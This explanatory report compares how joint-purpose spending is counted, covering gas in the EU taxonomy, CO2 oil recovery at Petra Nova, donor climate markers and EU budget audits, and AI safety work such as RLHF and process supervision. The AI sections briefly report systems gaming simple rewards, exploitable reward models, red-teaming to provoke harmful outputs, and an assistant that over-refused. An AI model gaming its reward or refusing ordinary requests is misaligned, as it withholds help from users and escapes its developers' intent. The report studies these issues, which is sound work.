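The Commission added gas despite protests from campaigners and dissent among its own members, according to SpaceDaily. The EU argued that gas and nuclear power are cleaner sources that can help during the transition to net zero. Leonore Gewessler, then Austria's climate minister, sued because she thought the decision would allow greenwashing. After losing, she said of the label that "where it says green, it is no longer truly green" (Euronews, 2025). The label matters because investments that carry it can sometimes attract cheaper capital. The 2022 regulation partly meets her objection by requiring specific disclosures for gas and nuclear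 activities, which should let readers who reject the label exclude those activities.

Austria's case against the Commission relied on 16 legal arguments, eight of them about gas, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2023). Luxembourg supported Austria, while nine countries, including France and Poland, supported the Commission. The EU's General Court dismissed the case on 10 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Austria’s action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025), the court found that the Commission had stayed within its powers and was entitled to its view that some gas activities can contribute substantially to limiting climate change. The court also endorsed reducing emissions in stages while allowing for security of supply.

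Austria has appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, as Vindobona's *Austria Appeals Against Taxonomy Ruling in Dispute over “Green” Nuclear Power* reported in November 2025. It argues that the General Court applied the wrong standard of review, and that the Commission broke procedural rules and decided a fundamental question it had no authority to decide. The appeal still appears to be pending.

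The Commission adopted revised taxonomy criteria on 26 November 2026. They cover energy among other sectors and should apply from January 2028, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *9 nyheter på EU:s hållbarhetsagenda*. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have four months to examine them and can take two more, according to The Brussels Times' *EU taxonomy overhaul clears €1.2 trillion in green investments for scrutiny*. If Austria wins its appeal and the court annuls the 2022 rules, the Commission will have to replace them. Because an appeal can concern only points of law, winning wouldn't establish that gas is not green, and new rules could conceivably include it again.

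## Carbon capture used to produce more oil

In enhanced oil recovery, an oil company injects captured carbon dioxide into an oil field. Some of the carbon dioxide stays underground, and the injection brings up oil that the company can sell. The same spending pays for both storage and oil production, whereas a gas plant sells only electricity, however people label it. Among climate cases, this is the closest to AI safety work that also improves the product, because both involve a joint cost.

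### From the power station to the oil field

Petra Nova, a capture project at a coal power station near Houston, Texas, follows the usual steps. Petra Nova Parish Holdings' *W.A. Parish Post-Combustion CO2 Capture and Sequestration Demonstration Project* (2020), the owners' final report to the US Department of Energy, describes them. A blower sends part of the exhaust from one coal unit through a solvent that absorbs the carbon dioxide. Steam heats the solvent to release the gas, which is then compressed and sent through an 81-mile pipeline to the West Ranch oil field. Wells there inject it into the rock, where it raises the pressure and mixes with the oil, so the oil flows more easily to the production wells.

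Much of the gas comes back up with the oil. The operator separates it, compresses it and reinjects it along with fresh gas from the power station. Some gets trapped on each pass, so the stored amount grows. *Carbon footprint of oil produced through enhanced oil recovery using carbon dioxide* (Gasós, Pini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share that stays underground falls to between 40% and 60% once the gas reaches the production wells. The rest doesn't escape as long as the operator keeps reinjecting it. At West Ranch, monitoring by the University of Texas found that 99.08% of the captured gas was stored.

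### The carbon account for one barrel

American operators inject between 300 and 600 kg of carbon dioxide per barrel of oil produced, according to IEA's *Can CO2-EOR really provide carbon-negative oil?* (2019). Each barrel emits about 500 kg, of which about 400 kg comes from burning the oil and 100 kg from producing, processing and transporting it. If all the injected gas stays underground, the project stores between 200 kg less and 100 kg more per barrel than the oil emits.

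The new barrel may also displace oil that someone else would have produced. If that oil would have caused the same 500 kg of emissions per barrel, the change in world emissions is 500 kg multiplied by the share of the new barrel that does not displace other oil, minus the amount stored. A negative result means the project lowers world emissions.

| Share of the barrel that displaces other oil | 300 kg stored | 600 kg stored |
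|---|---|---|
| None | +200 kg | −100 kg |
| 50% | −50 kg | −350 kg |
| 84% | −220 kg | −520 kg |
| All | −300 kg | −600 kg |

With 300 kg stored, the project's net emissions are zero when 40% of its oil displaces other oil. The 84% row uses an IEA estimate quoted in a fact sheet by CATF (2019), an environmental group that supports carbon capture. After subtracting further emissions that the table leaves out, the IEA found that each tonne of carbon dioxide used for oil recovery cut emissions by 0.63 tonnes. It still found a net cut with displacement as low as 50%.

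Nobody can observe the barrels that other producers didn't pump, just as nobody can observe what would have replaced a gas plant. Researchers therefore disagree about which row to use. Some attribute all the emissions from the oil to the project, while others assume that every barrel displaces one from another producer. The IEA's 84% came from a model of the oil market, which is better than assuming either extreme but still hard to check.

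The negative figures also depend on the assumption that the injected gas would otherwise have been in the atmosphere. But in 2019 more than 70% of the carbon dioxide that American operators injected came from natural underground deposits, and storing that gas again achieves nothing for the climate. The credit for storage can also be claimed only once, so if a power station calls its electricity low-carbon because it captured the gas, the oil company can't subtract the same gas from the emissions of its oil. The IEA concludes that oil can be "carbon-negative", in the sense of reducing the carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere, only if the injected gas came from the air or plant matter.

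### Carbon-neutral oil from captured air

Occidental, an American oil company, agreed in 2023 to buy Carbon Engineering, which develops machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air. Supporters of using this gas for oil recovery say it could make the oil carbon-neutral. Gasós and colleagues tested the idea with field data from 16 oil recovery projects, treating the injected gas as if it had come from the air.

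All 16 projects began by storing more than they emitted, because operators inject a lot of gas before much extra oil comes up. The balance typically reverses after about ten years, and a project usually lasts around twenty. By the end, 11 of the 16 had emitted more than they stored. A company could therefore publish an accurate figure for a project's first five years that is misleading about the project as a whole.

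The results were much worse when Gasós and colleagues included the oil that each field had produced before gas injection began. All 16 fields then emitted more than they stored, and half emitted between 3.7 and 6.6 times as much. This is mostly because removing oil frees too little space for the carbon dioxide. Burning a cubic metre of oil produces enough carbon dioxide to fill 3.4 cubic metres of the reservoir. Capture and injection also cause emissions, which the researchers allow for with an efficiency of 85%, so the operator has to store 3.4 ÷ 0.85 = 4 cubic metres to offset the total. Removing the oil frees only one cubic metre. The other three have to come from removing water, so oil can make up no more than about a quarter of the fluid taken out.

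An old field can meet that condition during gas injection, but only because the operator had already pumped out much of the oil and replaced it with water. Gasós and colleagues accept that there may be reasons to exclude past emissions for depleted fields, but not for new ones. Their test does not count the other oil a project displaces, so a project that fails it could still lower world emissions, though it would be wrong to call its oil carbon-neutral.

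### How much captured carbon goes to oil

About 45 million of the 62 million tonnes of carbon dioxide captured each year, or nearly three-quarters, goes to oil recovery, according to *Q&A* (Gabbatiss, 2026), an explainer from the climate news site Carbon Brief that uses IEA data from February 2026. About 49 million tonnes comes from fossil fuel processing, mainly plants that separate carbon dioxide from natural gas. These totals probably reflect the plants' capacity, which can exceed what they actually capture. The Global CCS Institute's *Global Status of CCS 2026* (2026) puts worldwide capacity slightly higher, at 68 million tonnes a year by the end of July, and warns that capacity is not the same as capture.

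Headline figures for stored carbon often include carbon injected into oil fields. In *First complete record of global underground CO₂ storage gives hope during COP30*, Li and Levey describe a register in which one American oil field project and one Brazilian oil field accounted for more than a third of the carbon stored in 2023. The register measures how much carbon is injected, so its totals don't subtract the emissions from the oil.

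### Petra Nova

The power company NRG Energy applied for a federal grant in 2009 to capture carbon from a small part of the Parish station's exhaust, equivalent to 60 megawatts of generation. Its oil field simulations showed that so little carbon dioxide would not bring up a meaningful amount of oil, so it enlarged the design to 240 megawatts.

NRG and its partner, the Japanese oil company JX Nippon, put together about $1bn, including $195m from the Department of Energy. About 60% went on the capture plant, the gas-fired unit that powers it and related costs. The rest paid for start-up costs and a share of the pipeline and oil field improvements. An auditor could count the whole $1bn as climate investment, or $600m, or nothing. Counting $600m treats the capture plant as separate from the oil business, even though oil sales were the reason to build it at that size.

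The capture rate also depends on how it is calculated. From 2017 to 2019 the plant captured 92.4% of the carbon dioxide in the exhaust it treated, against a target of 90%. CATF's *Six key ways Petra Nova has shown that carbon capture works* (2020) leads with this figure, which leaves out exhaust that bypassed the plant while it was shut. The plant captured 3.54 million tonnes over the three years, about 69% of what it would have captured at its full rate every day. Its owners had planned for 85%. IEEFA's *The ill-fated Petra Nova CCS project* (2025), from a think tank critical of carbon capture, estimates that the average capture rate may have been as low as 65–70%, or 55–58% after counting emissions from the gas turbine.

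Hart Energy's *Problems plagued US carbon capture project* reports outages on 367 days and attributes a little over a quarter of them to the capture facility, so the solvent and capture equipment were not the main problem. The gas-fired unit, the coal unit and the pipeline also caused stoppages, and Hurricane Harvey hit the oil field. Each part might have been fairly reliable by itself, but the project needed all of them to work at once.

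West Ranch produced over 4.2 million barrels through gas injection in those three years, so the project captured up to 840 kg per barrel. This is above the IEA's range and well above the 500 kg that a barrel emits, even without allowing for displacement. But these were the first three years of injection, when Gasós and colleagues would expect the best results, and the figure again leaves out the gas turbine.

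Petra Nova went offline in May 2020. The University of Edinburgh's *Petra Nova Carbon Capture Project Details* attributes the suspension to low oil prices and dates the restart to late 2023. According to a presentation by the project's former manager, published by the energy association USEA, the project had no income from the federal tax credit for carbon capture and relied on oil production for continuing revenue. The coal unit could run without the capture plant, so cheap oil gave the owners a reason to stop capturing carbon but not to stop burning coal. AI safety work that a lab funds because it improves a product may be just as vulnerable if the product stops needing it.

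### The 45Q tax credit

The United States pays for carbon capture mainly through a tax credit called 45Q, after its section of the tax code. Congress created the credit in 2008 for carbon that companies captured at factories and power stations and then stored or used for oil recovery. Congress extended it to carbon captured from the air and carbon used in products in 2018, and raised the rates in 2022.

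Until 2025 the credit favoured storage. A company that met conditions on wages and apprenticeships could claim $85 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it captured at a factory or power station and stored, but only $60 if it used the gas to produce oil. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, raised the rate for oil production to $85. RegFollower reports that the House of Representatives had voted to keep the $60 rate before a Senate panel proposed $85. The Payne Institute's *Keeping Up with Carbon* reports that the rate for carbon dioxide captured from the air is now $180 whether the company stores or reuses it, up from $130 for reuse.

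The higher rates for oil recovery apply only to equipment that enters service after the signing date, according to Clifford Chance's *Enhanced Oil Recovery and Carbon Capture* (2025). Construction must start before 2033, and companies can claim the credit for 12 years. A new plant that captured as much as Petra Nova did, about 1.18 million tonnes a year, would receive about $100m a year, compared with $71m at the old rate. Over 12 years it would collect $1.2bn, more than Petra Nova's original investment. At 300 to 600 kg of CO2 per barrel of oil, the credit is worth $25.50 to $51 a barrel.

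The old $25 gap in the credit partly compensated companies that stored carbon for having no oil to sell. Now a company that can choose between storage and oil recovery gets the same credit either way, and with oil recovery it can also sell the oil. The Payne Institute at the Colorado School of Mines expects the change to support more oil recovery.

The credit also treats oil more generously than other products. GAO's *Carbon Capture Tax Credit* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that a company making something like methanol from captured carbon must submit an analysis of the product's life-cycle emissions. If the company captured 12,500 tonnes and the analysis finds that only 40% counts as a saving, it gets $425,000. An oil producer that stored the same amount would get about $1.06m, because it doesn't have to subtract the emissions from its oil. Monitoring rules are also lighter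 for oil recovery than for dedicated storage. GAO found that the credit has several possible goals and that nobody in government has the job of judging whether it works. If the goal is to cut emissions, the credit should account for what happens to the oil, though it could reasonably ignore this if the goal is to support an industry.

### Climate investment or oil investment

The best argument for counting this spending as climate investment is that it pays for things the world will need anyway. The IEA's 2019 article argues that oil revenue lowers the cost of early capture projects, and that building several could make later ones cheaper. CATF's *CO₂ EOR Yields a 37% Reduction in CO₂ Emitted Per Barrel* adds that oil recovery encourages companies to build the infrastructure for capturing and storing large amounts of carbon. Without oil, many of these projects would struggle to find money.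 The IEA's *Policy and financing momentum sustain CCUS progress despite setbacks* (2026) reports delays and cancellations, and says that capture at American factories and power stations typically costs more than the $85 credit.

There is only weak evidence that the early projects made later ones cheaper. Gabbatiss cites a 2023 University of Oxford working paper that found no sign of learning or falling costs in carbon capture so far. Only one coal plant with carbon capture operates in the United States, nearly a decade after Petra Nova opened. Oil companies have also injected carbon dioxide since the early 1970s, so they probably learn little from another injection project. Capture still needs to become cheaper at places like cement works, but most captured carbon comes from gas processing, where separating out the carbon dioxide is already part of making the product.

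Pipelines are a better argument for counting this spending as climate investment, but only if other users can connect to them. Petra Nova's pipeline runs from one power station to one oil field, and the field's owners also own the pipeline. If the field later stopped producing oil but continued to accept carbon, the early spending would look much more like climate investment than it does now.

Critics object most to the extra oil. Gasós and colleagues estimate that using carbon captured from the air could cut oil's footprint by 10–32%, but they worry that companies will use the prospect of storage as a pretext for continuing to promote or fund fossil fuel production. This could happen even if every project lowered emissions on paper. Per-barrel estimates take demand for oil as given, but a company that earns money from both the oil and the credit has a reason to lobby to keep demand high.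 It also has a reason to keep old fields open longer, and per-barrel estimates of displacement are unlikely to capture that effect fully.

An investor who sees $1bn of "carbon capture" in an oil company's low-carbon budget would need to know where the company puts the captured gas. If it goes into a saline aquifer, a layer of rock filled with salty water, the project produces no oil, and the spending is about as easy to classify as spending on a wind farm. If it goes into an oil field, the company could spend the same amount on the same capture plant and receive the same tax credit while also increasing its oil output.

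## How public climate budgets count spending with two purposes

Governments have the same difficulty as that investor, but with thousands of projects a year. A donor country that pays for a flood-resistant road is buying both a road and some protection from climate change, and has to report how much it spent on the protection. By convention, officials in most governments sort projects into a few categories and count a fixed percentage of each category's cost towards the climate total. Auditors have examined some of the results in detail.

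### The Rio markers

Public climate budgets usually start from a set of labels called the Rio markers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, introduced them in the late 1990s to track aid that supports three UN environmental treaties. Officials score each aid project separately for mitigation (limiting climate change) and adaptation (coping with its effects).

The OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a handbook for these officials, defines the scores. A climate objective is "principal" if the donor would not have funded the project without it. It is "significant" if the project documents state it and the donor shaped the project to help meet it, but funded the project mainly for other reasons. Officials score a project as "not targeted" if they have examined it and found no real climate objective.

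The scores depend on what the donor intended and very little on outcomes. The handbook gives the example of a project that strengthens a health system against diseases carried by water and insects. The project can count as adaptation if the donor designed it because climate change is making those diseases more common. If the documents don't mention climate change, it can't count, even though the clinics might treat the same patients. The label is easy to check because an official only has to read the project file, but a donor can sometimes earn a better label by writing a better file. The handbook tries to prevent this by excluding vague declarations of intent and superficial additions, such as a green roof on a school that the donor is refurbishing anyway.

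A marker applies to the full value of a project, so a $100m road with a "significant" climate objective appears in the database as a $100m project. The OECD describes the markers as "descriptive rather than quantitative" and lets donors decide how much of the $100m to count as climate finance.

### How donors turn a label into a percentage

Donors report their climate finance to the UN climate convention, so they need to decide what percentage of each project's cost to count. The OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (2024) covers 30 donors, 20 of which mainly use fixed percentages. When climate is a project's principal objective, 19 of the 20 count the full cost and Switzerland counts 85%. They agree much less on how much to count when climate is a "significant" objective but not the principal one.

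The AI lab with the $1,000m research budget can use the same rules. Safety is the principal objective of its $30m of pure safety work, a significant objective of its $100m mixed project, and not an objective of its $870m of capability research. With a 40% weight on the mixed project, safety spending is $30m + 40% × $100m = $70m, or 7% of the budget.

| Weight for "significant" | Donors that use it | Safety's share at the lab |
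|---|---|---|
| 30% | Canada, New Zealand (50% for some disaster projects) | 6% |
| 40% | European Union, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Sweden | 7% |
| 50% | Austria, Denmark, Germany, Japan, Spain, Switzerland | 8% |
| 100% | Czechia, Iceland, Poland, Slovenia | 13% |

The 7% matches the share from the Shapley value only because $40m of the mixed project also counts as safety under the managers' estimates. The main advantage of the fixed weight is that it doesn't depend on those estimates. The 7% would stay the same if the managers changed them, and an auditor could check it with just a list of projects and their objectives.

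The drawback is that a mixed project counts at 40% whether safety was half the work or an afterthought. If the lab wrote a plausible safety objective into another $300m of its capability research, its share would rise from 7% to 19%, even if the research itself stayed the same. That is less than the 43% it could report by counting mixed projects in full, but it is still a large increase.

Some donors estimate the climate share of each project separately, and their figures suggest that 40% is often too high. At France's development agency, the most common share for projects with a significant climate objective was 22% for adaptation and 23% for mitigation. Finland's most common figures were 20% and 10%. The Netherlands normally uses 40%, but it chose weights between 1% and 27% for a few larger programmes that it assessed individually. These donors fund different projects, and the most common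 value isn't an average, so the comparison is rough. The lab's share would be 5% with a 20% weight.

Counting "principal" projects in full can also overstate the total. The French agency first estimates a project's climate share, then marks the project "principal" if the share is at least 50%. If the agency put that share at 55%, most other donors would count the whole project. ACT Alliance (2017), a coalition of church-based aid organisations, describes a water project in Uganda that Denmark reported as 100% climate finance, although only a limited part of it concerned climate change.

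### The European Union's 20% target

The EU adapted the markers for its own budget, after promising to spend at least 20% of it on climate action between 2014 and 2020. It counts 100% of spending that it expects to contribute substantially to its climate goals, 40% of spending that it expects to contribute moderately, and none of the rest. In 2021 the European Commission reported that the EU had spent €216bn on climate action, or 20.1% of the budget, just above the target.

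The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) concluded that the European Commission had overstated climate spending by at least €72bn. The court kept the three weights but reassessed which spending each should apply to. It put the total at about €144bn, or 13% of the budget. Farm spending accounted for almost €60bn of the overstatement, or more than 80%.

The largest disputed item was €17.5bn of payments to farmers. Farmers who receive these payments must follow rules on the environment, food safety and animal welfare, and can lose some of the money if they break them. The Commission used 20% of the payments as a stand-in for the penalty and applied the 40% weight to that, so it counted 8% of the roughly €219bn total as climate spending. The auditors would have counted none of it, because actual penalties were well below 20%, many farmers got only a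 warning, and they considered 8% too small to call a moderate contribution.

The auditors also rejected €16.1bn of support for farms in areas with poor natural conditions, which the Commission had counted in full as climate spending. The support helps prevent farmers from abandoning land, but it also encourages them to keep producing, and so to keep emitting. The auditors also disputed the 40% weight given to village renewal. Of the 17 such projects they sampled, ten were local roads and two had a link to climate action.

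Emissions from EU farms have not fallen since 2010, though they might have risen without the spending. But the auditors cite modelling studies that suggest farm emissions would be 2.5–4.2% lower without the direct payments, although some production would move abroad. The EU may therefore have counted a subsidy that raised emissions as climate spending. Its method has no negative weights, so a harmful project counts as zero. France labels both helpful and harmful spending in its national budget, and in 2020 it classed 6.6% as favourable to the environment and 1.7% as unfavourable.

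### Consistency and its limits

The Commission defends its method as easy to apply and cheap for national governments to run. When the auditors recommended building the green taxonomy into the method, the Commission agreed only in part, because the taxonomy will change and would make a stable series of figures impossible. Stability is a reasonable defence of a crude rule, because if the EU overstated its climate spending by the same proportion every year, the figures would still show whether that spending was rising.

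But the Commission changed its weights. It reassessed transport and energy projects from the 2014–2020 budget with weights from the next one, which raised the climate contribution of a fund called the Connecting Europe Facility from €11bn to €21bn. Without the extra €10bn, the Commission would have reported about 19.2% and missed its target. The weights also differed between funds. Rail projects counted at 100% in the Connecting Europe Facility, while similar ones counted at 40% in the EU's regional funds.

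The total also mixed money that governments had planned, committed and spent. Projects often run late or fall through, so planned figures tend to be too high. The Commission did use actual spending for the European Social Fund, but it added €1.5bn by including national governments' contributions as well as the EU's.

### The recovery fund and the next budget

The EU used the same three weights for its pandemic recovery fund, which had €648bn available by February 2024. Each country had to devote at least 37% of its allocation to climate action. The Commission put the overall share at 42.5%, or €275bn. The European Court of Auditors' *Green transition* (2024) estimates that the weights for three areas (new buildings, railways and electricity grids) overstated this by €34.5bn. Subtracting that leaves about 37.1%, so the estimated overstatement accounts for nearly all of the margin above the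 37% target.

The disagreement about buildings is partly about the baseline. EU law gave highly efficient new buildings a 40% weight, while the auditors preferred zero because a new building doesn't reduce existing energy use. Renovations normally got 40% too, but a renovation programme that cut energy demand by an average of at least 30% got 100%. A €100m renovation programme would therefore count as €40m of climate spending if its average savings were 29%, and as €100m if they were 30%.

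The Commission had tried to make the weights more precise by letting countries divide a project into parts and weight each part separately, but many didn't. Of the 24 investments the auditors examined in four countries, ten had not been divided. All ten had a 100% weight, and at least seven probably included work unrelated to climate. For building renovations, only Croatia had separated out the structural work and given it no climate weight. An AI company that reported whole projects under a similar system would have the same reason not to divide mixed ones.

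The auditors did find that the target prompted governments to include climate-related projects in their plans, such as renewable energy and building renovation. Some of these projects had already been waiting for funding. Still, a target can change behaviour even if the reported spending towards it is too high.

The Commission wants to keep the 0%, 40% and 100% weights for the 2028–2034 budget. It proposes a single list of weights for every EU programme, which should stop similar projects from getting different weights in different funds. The European Court of Auditors' *EU budget 2028-2034* (2026) welcomes the single list but objects that the totals would still come from estimates instead of actual spending. The auditors also consider some of the weights too high. For example, they would count cross-border energy infrastructure at 40% instead of the Commission's proposed 100%.

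The new target would be 35%, compared with 30% in the current budget, but this doesn't necessarily mean more climate spending. The 35% would also cover other environmental goals, including biodiversity, which currently has a separate target, and it would be calculated on a budget total that excludes security and defence. The auditors warn that the two percentages are not comparable.

### Paying only the incremental cost

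By contrast, the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund that supports environmental projects in developing countries, pays only the incremental cost of a global environmental benefit.

Suppose a country plans to build a coal plant for $200m, and could get the same electricity from a wind farm for $250m. The country would have spent $200m anyway, so a fund that covers only the incremental cost pays the other $50m. A donor that financed the whole wind farm would report $100m of climate finance if it applied a 40% weight, or $250m if it called climate the principal objective. The incremental figure is the lowest of the three and the easiest to defend, because it excludes what the country would have spent without the fund.

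The incremental cost also depends entirely on the coal plant, which nobody will build if the project goes ahead. If the country would otherwise have built a $230m gas plant, that cost is $20m. The country knows its own plans better than the fund does, and gets a larger grant if it claims it would have built the cheaper, dirtier plant. A country that has decided to phase out coal could get less than one that has done nothing, because the wind farm is already part of its plans.

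The baseline can also change while a project is under way. If the price of wind turbines falls until the wind farm costs no more than the coal plant, the incremental cost drops to zero, even though the country may still be unable to borrow the money to build it. The wind farm also gives nearby towns cleaner air, which the country might have been willing to pay for, so someone has to decide whether to deduct the value of that benefit from the grant. The GEF's founding rules refer to "agreed" incremental costs, and the fund and the country do have to negotiate the figure, since neither can observe it.

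A government that offered to pay the AI lab's incremental cost of safety would have to negotiate the same way, because the lab would collect more if its managers gave a low estimate of what the usefulness-only version would cost.

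## Training on human feedback: a safety method that made products better

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the best-known AI safety methods, trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. People usually prefer answers that are both less harmful and more useful, so the same human judgments and training run serve both goals. A developer who wanted only usefulness would run nearly the same project, which makes spending on RLHF a joint cost of safety and usefulness.

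### From simulated robots to language models

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it a numerical reward for good behaviour. Programmers can easily write a reward based on a video game score, but not one for scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues pointed out that a simple formula for such a goal often produces a system that earns a high reward without doing what people wanted. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, linked this to concerns about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values. They therefore had a safety motive from the start, although they also wanted a method cheap enough to use.

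Researchers showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict the contractors' choices, and its predictions served as the reward for training the system. The robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, although it was unclear how to write a reward for one by hand. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

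In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained to predict the next word on web pages. They trained the resulting model, InstructGPT, in three steps.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, which are the requests people type. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
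2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The researchers trained the model from the first step to produce answers with high scores on another 31,000 prompts, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

The reward model turns two scores, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that a person would prefer answer A:

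P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

For a prompt x and an answer y, the third step maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the current model gives that answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

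Suppose β is 0.1, and a good answer scores 3.0 and has become ten times as likely as before. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so the penalty is 0.1 × 2.3, or 0.23, and the net score is about 2.8. The reward model might mistakenly give a nonsensical answer 3.5. But if training has made that answer a billion times as likely, the penalty is 2.1 and the net score is only 1.4. The penalty therefore makes training less likely to reinforce the reward model's mistakes.

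The formula has no separate term for safety. If a contractor prefers an answer because it is accurate, polite and well written, that one choice rewards all three qualities. When goals conflicted, for example because a user asked for something harmful, Ouyang and colleagues gave priority to helpfulness during training but asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The training data therefore leaned towards usefulness, even though OpenAI's alignment team ran the project.

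### What InstructGPT gained

Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

The safety results were more mixed. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. However, the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

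InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request it was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when the prompt asked for toxic text it was much more toxic. It also did no better on tests of social bias. A model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following harmful ones, and Ouyang and colleagues thought that perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

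All this took very little compute. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day. Training the largest InstructGPT took 4.9 for the imitation step and 60 for the reinforcement learning, together about 1.8% of GPT-3's total. The safety share of the model's training compute would have been under 2% if OpenAI had counted all of this as safety, and zero if it had counted mixed work as capability. These figures leave out experimental runs and the contractors' pay, but Ouyang and colleagues describe those costs as modest too.

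"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" concluded in 2022 that spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for OpenAI's customers. That is a good argument for RLHF, but a company with no interest in safety would find it just as persuasive.

### An alignment tax with either sign

The alignment tax is the performance, money or time lost by making a model safer, and it is negative when the safety method also improves the model. InstructGPT had a positive tax at first, because RLHF made it worse at some reading comprehension tests and at translating French into English. The researchers fixed most of this by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the RLHF training, although InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on a few tests. They wanted a low tax because a high one would give companies a reason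 to use less aligned models.

Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest alignment methods did not reduce the performance of large models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) then tested RLHF on models of different sizes. After this training, the smaller models did worse on a wide range of language tests, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better on almost all of them. The large models that specialised in code also got better at writing Python, although the human feedback contained very little code. Bai and colleagues saw little reason to release a model without this kind of training.

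Size may not fully explain the difference. Bai and colleagues note that contractors gave feedback mostly on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the feedback may have suited large models better than small ones.

The overall gain also combined the effects of two kinds of training that conflicted. For helpfulness, contractors asked the model for help and chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful answer so that the model could learn to avoid it. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. An earlier version of the assistant refused so readily that the researchers expected it to be very hard to provoke but not very helpful. They partly corrected this by training with more helpfulness prompts.

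The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was weaker in larger models. When the researchers made harmlessness ten times as important in training, the smallest reward model's accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4%, while the largest one's fell by 1.5%. So the negative tax at 52 billion parameters reflects helpfulness and harmlessness training combined. Harmlessness training alone might well have had a positive tax.

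### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, whereas outcome supervision judges only the final answer. The OpenAI study *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) argued that process supervision is better for both alignment and mathematics. Outcome supervision rewards a model for reaching the right answer even if its reasoning was bad. Process supervision rewards reasoning that people endorse and can interpret more easily.

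Contractors labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to maths problems. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied the probabilities to score a whole solution. A solution with ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being correct, would score about 60%. A second model generated many solutions to each problem, and the researchers used the reward model to select the one with the highest score.

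This method solved 78.2% of 500 problems from the standard MATH set. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, process supervision picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for outcome supervision and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical data, and process supervision still did clearly better.

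This is good evidence of a negative alignment tax in mathematics, but weaker evidence of the alignment benefit. Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. They showed that process supervision is better for choosing between solutions, but did not test whether a model trained with it would reason more honestly.

The same study can also count as capability research. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) includes process supervision among its enhancements to existing models and puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%. Both descriptions are accurate, so a lab could record the cost of the 800,000 labels as either safety or capability spending.

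A method that is both safer and better should spread without pressure from regulators, at least until something cheaper works well enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that outcome rewards are cheap and easy to scale when a computer can check the answer, whereas process rewards are harder to collect and easier to exploit if designers specify them badly. The Chinese company DeepSeek used automatic, rule-based rewards at large scale to train its R1 model to reason. If companies adopt process supervision only because it improves performance, they have little reason to keep it once cheap automatic checks work well enough, much as Petra Nova's owners stopped capturing carbon when oil prices fell.

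### What safety training costs reasoning models

Models like R1 write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and safety training can damage this ability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. One set of examples used a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The other, from the SafeChain dataset, used long reasoning. They then measured the model's accuracy on three maths and science tests, and how often it gave harmful answers to harmful questions.

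| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much more capable but also much more likely to give harmful answers. Training it on short refusals almost eliminated those answers, but left it worse at reasoning than before the reasoning training. Training it on SafeChain roughly halved the harmful answers and lowered its accuracy by seven points.

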